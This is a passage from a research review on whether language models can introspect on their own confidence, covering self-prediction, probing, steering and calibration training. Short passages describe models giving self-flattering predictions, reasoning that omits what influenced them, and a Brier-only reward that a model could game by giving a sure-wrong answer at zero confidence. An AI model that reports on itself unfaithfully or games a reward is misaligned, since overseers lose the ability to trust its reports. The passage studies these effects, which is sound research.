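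The advantage was limited to short, simple responses. The trained models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, for example. They also had no advantage at predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### Judgments of grammar

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) looked for privileged access in 21 open models that had no training in self-prediction. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's own preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable,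 and measured how strongly its replies favoured one.

They then checked whether a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models'. A model could pass this test without introspecting, because its replies tend to match the probabilities of similar models, and it is most similar to itself. The researchers therefore included models that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and adjusted statistically for how similar each pair's probabilities were. After this adjustment, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-copies. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave the same result. Song and colleagues say that Binder's comparison lacked this control for similarity.

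The control may be too strict. If a model's replies reproduced its own probabilities exactly, they would match another model's probabilities just as well as the two models' probabilities match each other. Similarity between the models would then fully explain that match, and the test would detect no introspection in a model that reported its own state perfectly. However, the models in this experiment were far from perfect reporters, since the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was never above 0.25 on the sentence pairs that the researchers analysed.

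Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result does not rule out introspection in larger commercial models, and *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) repeats the caution. It suggests that models may use different knowledge of language to judge sentences than to generate text. If so, a model could answer grammar questions very well while its answers told us little about its own probabilities. Similarly, when reporting confidence, a model might accurately judge how often questions of a certain kind get wrong answers without consulting the state that produced its own answer.

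### Broader descriptions of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can describe their own tendencies. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them both with and without reasoning. In nine evaluations, they measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under various conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each MMLU subject. They then asked for predictions of these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

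| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a general description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

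More information improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers has an unfair advantage in this table because averaging reduces random error. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers separately with its own behaviour (0.27) and with other models' behaviour (0.25).

Such a small difference could mean that models lack self-knowledge or that they all behave alike, leaving nothing distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula

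Model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for instance, the share is 0.56. On tests of whether agents follow a policy, the share was as high as 0.97, so the models had a great deal to know about themselves. In two such tests, asking a model about itself did work better than asking about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But the other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

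The evaluation closest to confidence measured how many questions a model answered correctly in each subject. The model-specific share was only about 0.04, because the models did poorly in the same subjects. A model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the average scores of other models, but only 0.43 with its own predictions, even when it had seen the questions. A user who wants to know which subjects a model is weak in would learn much more from other models' scores than from asking it.

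The models predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The average difference was 0.15 when they had only a description. They also predicted higher test scores for themselves. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in confidence ratings. In both cases, the personal wording made the answers more favourable but no more informative about the model.

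### Acting on confidence without reporting it

A model might use information about itself that it can't put into words. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, Ackerman tests this with a game. A model first answers a set of hard questions, which shows what it knows. In the game, it sees each question and can answer it or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should pass along the questions it would get wrong.

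Ackerman tested 11 models released by mid-2025. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require reasoning, eight of them scored higher than they would have by delegating at random. Only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. The other nine may still have had self-knowledge, because some lost points by delegating too often, and some gave wrong answers in the game to questions they had answered correctly before.

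To separate self-knowledge from these problems, Ackerman calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer or delegate and whether its first answer had been right. Most models had a positive correlation on every set of questions, but no correlation exceeded 0.32. For example, a model that first got 50 of 100 questions right would have a correlation of 0.32 if it then chose to answer 33 of those 50 and 17 of the 50 it got wrong. If it chose 50 questions at random, it would answer about 25 from each group.

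The game shows that models act on some estimate of their chances of answering correctly, but not where the estimate comes from. It doesn't compare the model with an observer, such as a second model that decides when the first should delegate. Ackerman points out that models can use surface cues such as the length of a question, and says that they rely on signs of difficulty even when these don't predict their own mistakes. After statistical adjustment for some of these cues, the choices of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, still tracked their knowledge on all four sets of questions in the study. But the adjustment can't account for cues that weren't measured.

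A second game in the same study makes difficulty irrelevant. Ackerman shows a model a multiple-choice question it has answered before, says its answer was wrong and tells it to choose a different one. To do so reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". But Ackerman suspects that all but one of them did this without anticipating their own answers, perhaps by another strategy such as choosing more randomly.

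### Detecting a state that researchers have planted

In all of these tests, researchers have to infer a model's internal state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, avoided this problem by creating the state. The researcher steers the model by adding a concept vector to its activations, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models detect the injection in two ways. They infer it from a prompt that seems abnormal, and they directly access their internal state. Through direct access, they can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify which concept was added.

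*Can LLMs Introspect?* also treats anomaly detection as an alternative explanation for such results. It adds that when a model is tested on labeling its own internal states, some of the labels can be predicted from plain embeddings of the input, which are numerical summaries of the text. In those cases, a correct label doesn't show that the model has read its internal state, because an observer with the same text could have produced it.

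Even if models have direct access to some internal states, that access may not help them report confidence. Noticing that something is unusual is much less informative than telling a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance. An injected vector is also an artificial disturbance, whereas a model that confidently believes something false may have nothing abnormal to detect.

### If confidence is mostly a judgment of difficulty

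If a model estimates its own correctness mainly from how hard the question is for models like it, its confidence can still be useful, but it has no special authority about whether it is right. A user could instead ask a stronger model, or train a predictor on records of past answers if she has them. Xiao and colleagues used their generalized model to decide which answers to withhold. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, this method let through 30% more answers than relying on Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

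The difficulty of a question is least reliable as a guide to a model's accuracy where the model differs from others. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy history questions correctly, but only 40% of easy questions about Hungarian history, because its training data contained little about Hungary. If it bases its confidence on difficulty, it will state 90% confidence in its answers about Hungary. A calibration test would probably miss the problem. If such questions make up 2% of the test, the error of 0.5 adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

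For the same reason, a user couldn't settle a disagreement between two models by trusting the more confident one. The question is equally hard for both models, so any difference in their confidence would mostly reflect a general tendency to give high or low numbers. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest this limitation exists. When only one of two models would be right, even a model's own activations predicted its success barely better than chance. They measured this before the models had answered, and comparing the answers might help more.

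An auditor who asks a model "How confident are you?" to learn about its internal state would instead learn how often models get such questions right. She can check for this by having two models rate each other's answers. If each model's ratings match the other's stated confidence equally closely, neither the ratings nor the stated confidence is evidence that either model is describing itself.

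## What produces a model's stated confidence and whether it guides action

Researchers can't tell from a model's replies alone whether it works out its confidence when asked or reports an estimate it has already formed, so they have looked for evidence in its activations. They have also tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does, such as whether it answers a question or declines to.

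### When the model forms its estimate

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a model produces its stated confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates the question and answer together only when it is asked for its confidence. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

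They tested the hypotheses mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where they work. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then told it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The ratings were fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The two most important tokens in this prompt are the newline right after the answer and the final colon, after which the model writes its rating. Gemma computes activations for each token in 62 layers, and these depend only on the text up to that token. The request for a rating comes after the newline, so it can't affect the activations there. If those activations contain an estimate that affects the rating, the model must have formed it without being asked.

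The first experiment used steering. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding the vector at the newline raised the model's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. These effects were strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at the first token of the answer or at the colon that introduces the answer.

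In the second experiment, called patching, the researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, which removed the model's information about the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, which is unsurprising because the model computes its rating directly from those activations.

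The newline passes on information about confidence as well as the content of the answer. The researchers tested this by copying the newline's activations from one question to another, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. These shifts were larger than those caused by swapping activations between two questions of similar confidence, and the effect peaked at layer 26.

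The last experiment traced the path of the information. A token takes in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can switch off between chosen tokens. The experiment used a short prompt that called for a digit from 0 to 9 and had few tokens between the newline and the final colon.

| What the researchers blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon from reading the question and answer | about 10% |
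| Final colon from reading an irrelevant token | about 10% |
| Final colon from reading the newline | about 21% |
| Newline from reading the answer | about 20% |

Blocking the newline from reading the answer mattered most at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from reading the newline mattered most at layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with the newline collecting an evaluation from the answer and the colon picking it up later. The colon doesn't seem to evaluate the answer from scratch.

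This doesn't rule out all computation on request, because the model could also evaluate the answer at the tokens between the newline and the colon, of which the longer prompt has more than a hundred. With that prompt, stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the newline could read it, 40% still changed, so the newline made up for less than half of the loss. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one.

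It is also uncertain whether the model evaluates an answer while writing it. The researchers point out that a model computes the same activations for a text whether it wrote or read it, but this is true only if everything before the text is also the same. Gemma had seen different instructions when it first answered. In the main experiment, the prompt opened with a reference to "an answer you previously provided", which might signal that the model will have to judge the answer.

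The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for ratings from 0 to 100, and for mathematical and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning, patching and swapping the newline again affected the rating, but erasing the newline's information did not. Information about confidence had built up over the course of the reasoning, so the model probably had a source for it besides the newline.

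### An evaluation first and a report afterwards

The stored estimate reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Gemma's first answer token is computed from the activations at the colon that introduces the answer, yet interfering with those activations had no effect on its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

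Psychologists call confidence first-order if it comes from the same signal that produced a decision, and second-order if it comes from a separate evaluation. Only a second-order system can detect a mistake it has just made. The results favour a second-order account, but they don't show that the extra 38% reflects the quality of the answer. Some of it could come from features such as familiar wording, which Kim and Kang found raises stated confidence.

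Gemma seems to combine the transparency method with direct self-report within one prompt, first evaluating an answer about the world and then reporting the result without evaluating the answer again. The economist would do the same if she worked out her 30% in the morning and repeated it when a colleague asked at lunch.

Gertler's objection that a question can create the belief it asks about is weaker here, because the estimate exists before the request. But the estimate doesn't carry over to a new conversation, where the model has to evaluate the answer again and can get a different result. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs had a correlation of 0.63.

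If a model has formed its estimate by the time it reads the request, asking "How likely is it?" rather than "How confident are you?" can affect only how the model retrieves that estimate and turns it into a number. Text that comes before the answer could change the estimate itself, which might help explain why models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Kumaran and colleagues did not vary the wording within each type of prompt.

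### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how closely models' evaluations of their answers match the accuracy of those answers, using three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space.

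In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

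The small cosine between the two probe directions is weak evidence for this. The directions may differ partly because the researchers trained the accuracy probe on prompts that asked only for an answer, and the confidence probe on prompts that asked only for a rating. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to perpendicular. Even probes for related quantities can be nearly perpendicular, because different combinations of activations can carry the same information.

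In a second comparison, Miao and Ungar avoided the difference in prompts by using a single prompt for both directions. They calculated the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and calculated the accuracy direction the same way. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to 0.26. When the prompt asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with higher stated confidence tended to be associated with lower accuracy.

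Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". The name is too broad, because they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They measured the effect of a prompt that asks for both tasks at once. They also report that steering the model's stated confidence under this joint prompt made its answers less accurate, so the two tasks seem to interfere with each other in these models.

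The effect of actual reasoning varies between models. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration in models trained to reason at length, but sometimes worsened it in ordinary ones. It made hardly any difference in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model that predicts news events from a set of articles, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They had the model answer each question both after reasoning and with the reasoning left blank. On the main test, its average confidence on each question with reasoning correlated at 0.90 with its average confidence without it, and was neither higher nor lower overall. Two thirds of the time, the model gave the same answer without reasoning as it usually gave with it. It had apparently formed most of its estimate while reading the articles, although its instructions had asked for a probability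 from the start.

Steering shows more directly that Miao and Ungar's confidence direction affects what a model says. Adding the direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average stated confidence on MMLU from 48.5% to 88.3%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 18.9%. But Miao and Ungar found the direction by comparing activations under 11 prompts that instruct the model to express different levels of confidence, so it may partly represent following such an instruction.

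They then used the accuracy probe's reading to decide how far to steer each report, and say that this cut calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. The result may be useful, but the stated confidence now comes from the probe, so whether it is an honest report depends on whether the probe found the model's belief. The same doubt arises when researchers train a model to report a probe's reading.

### What a probe can show

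The main experiment by Sarfati and colleagues seems to show that a forecasting model's internal confidence is better calibrated than its stated confidence. They trained probes on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B to predict whether its forecasts would be correct. The table compares the probe they chose with the model's stated confidence, and does the same for two general-purpose models on similar questions.

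| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the forecasting model, the probe has half the calibration error of the stated confidence but is no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to the outcomes of earlier forecasts but left the stated confidence unadjusted. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with these records could remove much of the error, without looking inside the model, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. The order of the forecasts would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

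A test on competition mathematics suggests that such recalibration is sometimes enough. For a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative, recalibrated token probability. The probe had the higher AUROC for both models.

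Rescaling can't explain the probe's advantage in AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the model's reasoning revealed the answer or the probability before the end, which could have helped the probe. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than the stated number's, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash the remaining advantage was 0.055, and the interval included zero. GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore contain information about correctness that its stated number doesn't reflect.

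A probe may predict a model's mistakes from its activations even if the model doesn't believe it will make them. Suppose a student's handwriting becomes cramped when she answers chemistry questions, which she often gets wrong. A teacher with her old exams could use the handwriting to predict her mistakes, even if she felt sure of every answer. The prediction would depend on something about the student, but the teacher would be the one who knew that cramped writing goes with mistakes. A probe trained on outcomes may similarly pick up the topic or difficulty of a question. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations generally predict a model's success about as well as its own do.

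A probe trained on a model's stated confidence is limited because it learns to predict the report whether or not the report is sincere. Nobody can train a probe directly on the model's credences, because there is no record of them.

Sarfati and colleagues provide better evidence that their probe is related to the forecasts themselves. They removed articles from the prompt one at a time, or added a misleading one, and compared the resulting changes in the probe's reading and the model's stated probability. Over 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their direction was the same 84% of the time. Because the reading changes with the evidence and with the model's own forecast, it is a more plausible sign of belief than a reading that only predicts outcomes.

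The same test shows that the model's written reasoning is a worse guide to what influenced it than its stated probability. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, but in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for such cases, although the stated probability had also shifted when the article was removed. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, the model gave an answer influenced by something its explanation left out.

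Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also argue that models know more than they say. They wrote 1,400 multi-step arithmetic exercises and put a wrong result into an earlier step of 900 of them. They then trained probes on four small models, one of which they ran both with and without extended reasoning. The models almost never hedged, but the probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error they hadn't been trained on.

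The same probes did no better than chance, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53, at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. This result is less surprising given that the researchers trained the probes to detect errors in the context, not to predict outcomes. The models that didn't use extended reasoning also solved only 23% to 31% of the exercises without planted errors, so there were few cases in which an error could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

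The evidence about the models' stated confidence is even weaker. The paper states that they almost always gave either the lowest or the highest confidence score and were wrong about equally often at each, but it reports no figures. A confidence score for the final answer is also a poor test of whether a model can report a mistake in an earlier step. Asking the model whether that step is wrong would be a more direct test.

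Goel and colleagues say that their probes show only that the information is present. When they had a model redo the faulty step, the probe indicated an error in 32% to 39% of cases instead of 96% to 100%, but the answers did not get more accurate. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read Gemma's confidence from the token after the newline, even though steering there had no effect on the rating. To treat a probe's reading as the model's belief, a researcher would also need to show that changing the underlying activations changes what the model does.

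### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

Choosing whether to answer or abstain is a simple action that should depend on confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether it does in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, recalibrated it using other questions, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

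GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to answer. Its decisions followed its earlier confidence much more closely. A rise of 10 points in recalibrated token probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 other runs.

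Stated confidence and recalibrated token probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, each helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a credence is partly whatever guides a model's choices, neither measure captures all of it. A researcher who judged one measure by the other would mistake some of the difference for unfaithful reporting.

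The researchers suggest that both measures come from a richer internal estimate. In Gemma, a probe on the token just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in recalibrated token probability, and neither measure predicted the other better than the probe did. But in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test, the token before the answer contained little information about confidence. The results probably differ because a multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before it picks one.

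To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma on 500 questions. It abstained on 28% of them without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7% when steered towards high confidence. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to confidence moving between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model needed to answer.

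These effects are large, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The researchers built the steering vector from activations recorded just before the model chose, using the difference between its probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option (option 5). Adding such a vector would make the model abstain less often even if the vector represented only a tendency to avoid option 5. The two-thirds figure has the same problem, since moving probability away from the abstain option is almost the same as abstaining less. A vector built from activations recorded before the model was given the option to abstain would be a better test.

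### Commitment to an answer and its correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separates the two stages more cleanly. A model answers a question and rates its confidence without any mention of abstaining. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, in which case an imaginary user will receive it, or to say "I don't know". Kumaran then asks which of two things the confidence predicts better: whether the model commits, or whether the answer is right. The measure is

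Gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on two sets of questions, and four reasoning models on four sets. The table gives the median gap.

| Measure of confidence | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Stated as a number | 0.20 | not tested |
| Token probability | 0.02 | −0.03 |

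Stated confidence predicted the model's actions considerably better than it predicted whether the model was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well, though it is a less complete measure of uncertainty in reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a warning in the prompt, which had encouraged caution. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer, not an estimate of correctness.

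A positive gap doesn't prove this, as Kumaran recognises, because anyone who acts on an imperfect estimate will produce one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.9 to half of her claims and 0.6 to the other half. Her confidence then predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. If she bets only on the claims she gave 0.9, her confidence predicts her bets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.30, even though her numbers are honest estimates of the truth.

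Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence the part that token probability could predict and examined the remainder. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't predict was informative about both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

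Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the rest of it would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision to commit to an answer. This holds only if the noise is different each time. If a model misjudges an answer the same way when rating it and when deciding whether to commit to it, the misjudgement will predict the decision without predicting correctness. An ordinary false belief has this effect, since someone convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so confidently and will also bet on it.

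The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Stated confidence partly reflects something that affects or accompanies the model's choices but has little to do with whether its answers are right. This could be a readiness to commit that is separate from belief, or an inaccurate belief. The difference matters little to a user, who has reason to distrust the number either way. It matters more to an auditor, because the report would be sincere if it reflected an inaccurate belief.

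Part of the gap may also come from the procedure. The model rates its confidence and decides whether to commit after it has a finished answer, while token probability comes from when it is choosing the answer. The two judgements might agree more simply because both are about the same finished answer.

Evidence from inside the models supports a common source for stated confidence and the decision to abstain. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations directly after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model later abstained. The probed activations are roughly where Kumaran and colleagues had found the stored estimate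 in Gemma 3, so the evaluation the model reports is probably related to the one it acts on.

### Abstention as evidence of a credence

Bayesians who infer credences from choices would welcome these experiments, since a model's decision to answer doesn't depend on how it talks about itself. But Dogramaci's objection applies here, because different combinations of credences and desires can explain the same choice. A model that is 60% confident will answer if it requires only 50% confidence, while a model that is 80% confident will abstain if it requires 90%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the four main models abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4%, so the researchers left it out. The prompt included the advice "better to be safe than sorry", which may have affected some models more than others.

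One way to separate confidence from caution is to tell the model how much confidence to require. The researchers instructed each model to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage sure, and varied this threshold from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, they estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, and with both figures in percent, it is

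Threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

where confidence is the recalibrated token probability. At 80% confidence this gives 1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46.4. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80. GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the instruction asked for only 46%.

This difference has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may be 80% confident but apply a stricter threshold than the one it was given, or it may apply the given threshold to a confidence much lower than its token probability suggests. Its choices fit both explanations, so we can't infer its credence from them alone.

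How often a model abstains also depends on the wording of the instruction. The prompt used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases with another model's help and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The choice of paraphrase presumably didn't affect Gemma's confidence in its answers.

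Comparisons within one model and one prompt are safer, because any general caution then affects every question in the same way. If a model keeps answering one question until the threshold reaches 90% but stops answering another at 40%, it is probably more confident about the first, even if neither figure is its actual credence.

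## Training models to state their confidence

Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence better, but they first have to decide what counts as better. The model in the earlier example gives the same answer in 90 of 100 samples and is right 60% of the time when its samples agree this often. One researcher might train it to say 60%, to match its accuracy, and another to say 90%, to match its consistency, even if both ask it "How confident are you?"

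### How the target determines the best report

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the chance of being right. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 for reporting 0.9. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

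If the researcher instead uses the model's sampling agreement as the target, the penalty is (q − 0.9)², which is 0 for a report of 0.9 and 0.09 for a report of 0.6. A model trained on outcomes therefore learns to estimate how often such answers are right, while one trained on agreement learns to estimate how often it would give the same answer again.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model with limited information and computation can be uncertain about an answer, even though the answer is either right or wrong. In practice, p, the chance that the answer is right, is the share of right answers among the cases the model can't tell apart. If the model can recognise only that a question involves multiplying large numbers, its best report is its average accuracy on such questions. By reporting that average, it can get the lowest penalty available to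 it without having a credence in the particular answer.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans, the first researchers to train a model this way, used such averages in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem, then trained it on about 10,000 problems to state its accuracy on that type of problem as its confidence. They acknowledged that this could produce poor labels. An easy problem like 10 × 10 would get a low confidence if GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

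They tested the trained model on new kinds of problems and compared it with a constant confidence chosen to fit the training problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's Brier score was 0.220, better than the constant's 0.341. On multiplication and division, the model did no better than the constant, with scores of 0.155 and 0.153. The model was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those questions and 21% on the training problems, and the model had not fully adjusted to the difference.

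Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated without being honest, for instance by imitating a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it didn't share. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, because the arithmetic problems that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people. But their training labels reflected only GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem, not its confidence in a particular answer.

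Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well instead of giving it outputs to copy. The Brier penalty alone is a bad reward if the model also chooses the answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, a calibrated report receives an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but 0 when p is 0. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

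Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibrated report now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. They then tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six sets it hadn't trained on, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares the trained model with the original and with a version rewarded only for right answers. It also shows confidences for that version's answers from a separate model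 trained to predict whether those answers were right.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New sets: ECE | New sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

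The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. It also improved calibration on the new sets, where rewarding only right answers had made it worse. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on the new sets the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 100%.

The fall in ECE on HotpotQA makes the improvement look larger than it was. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. It could have achieved some of that improvement by judging the evidence it was given, noticing when the text lacked a paragraph it needed.

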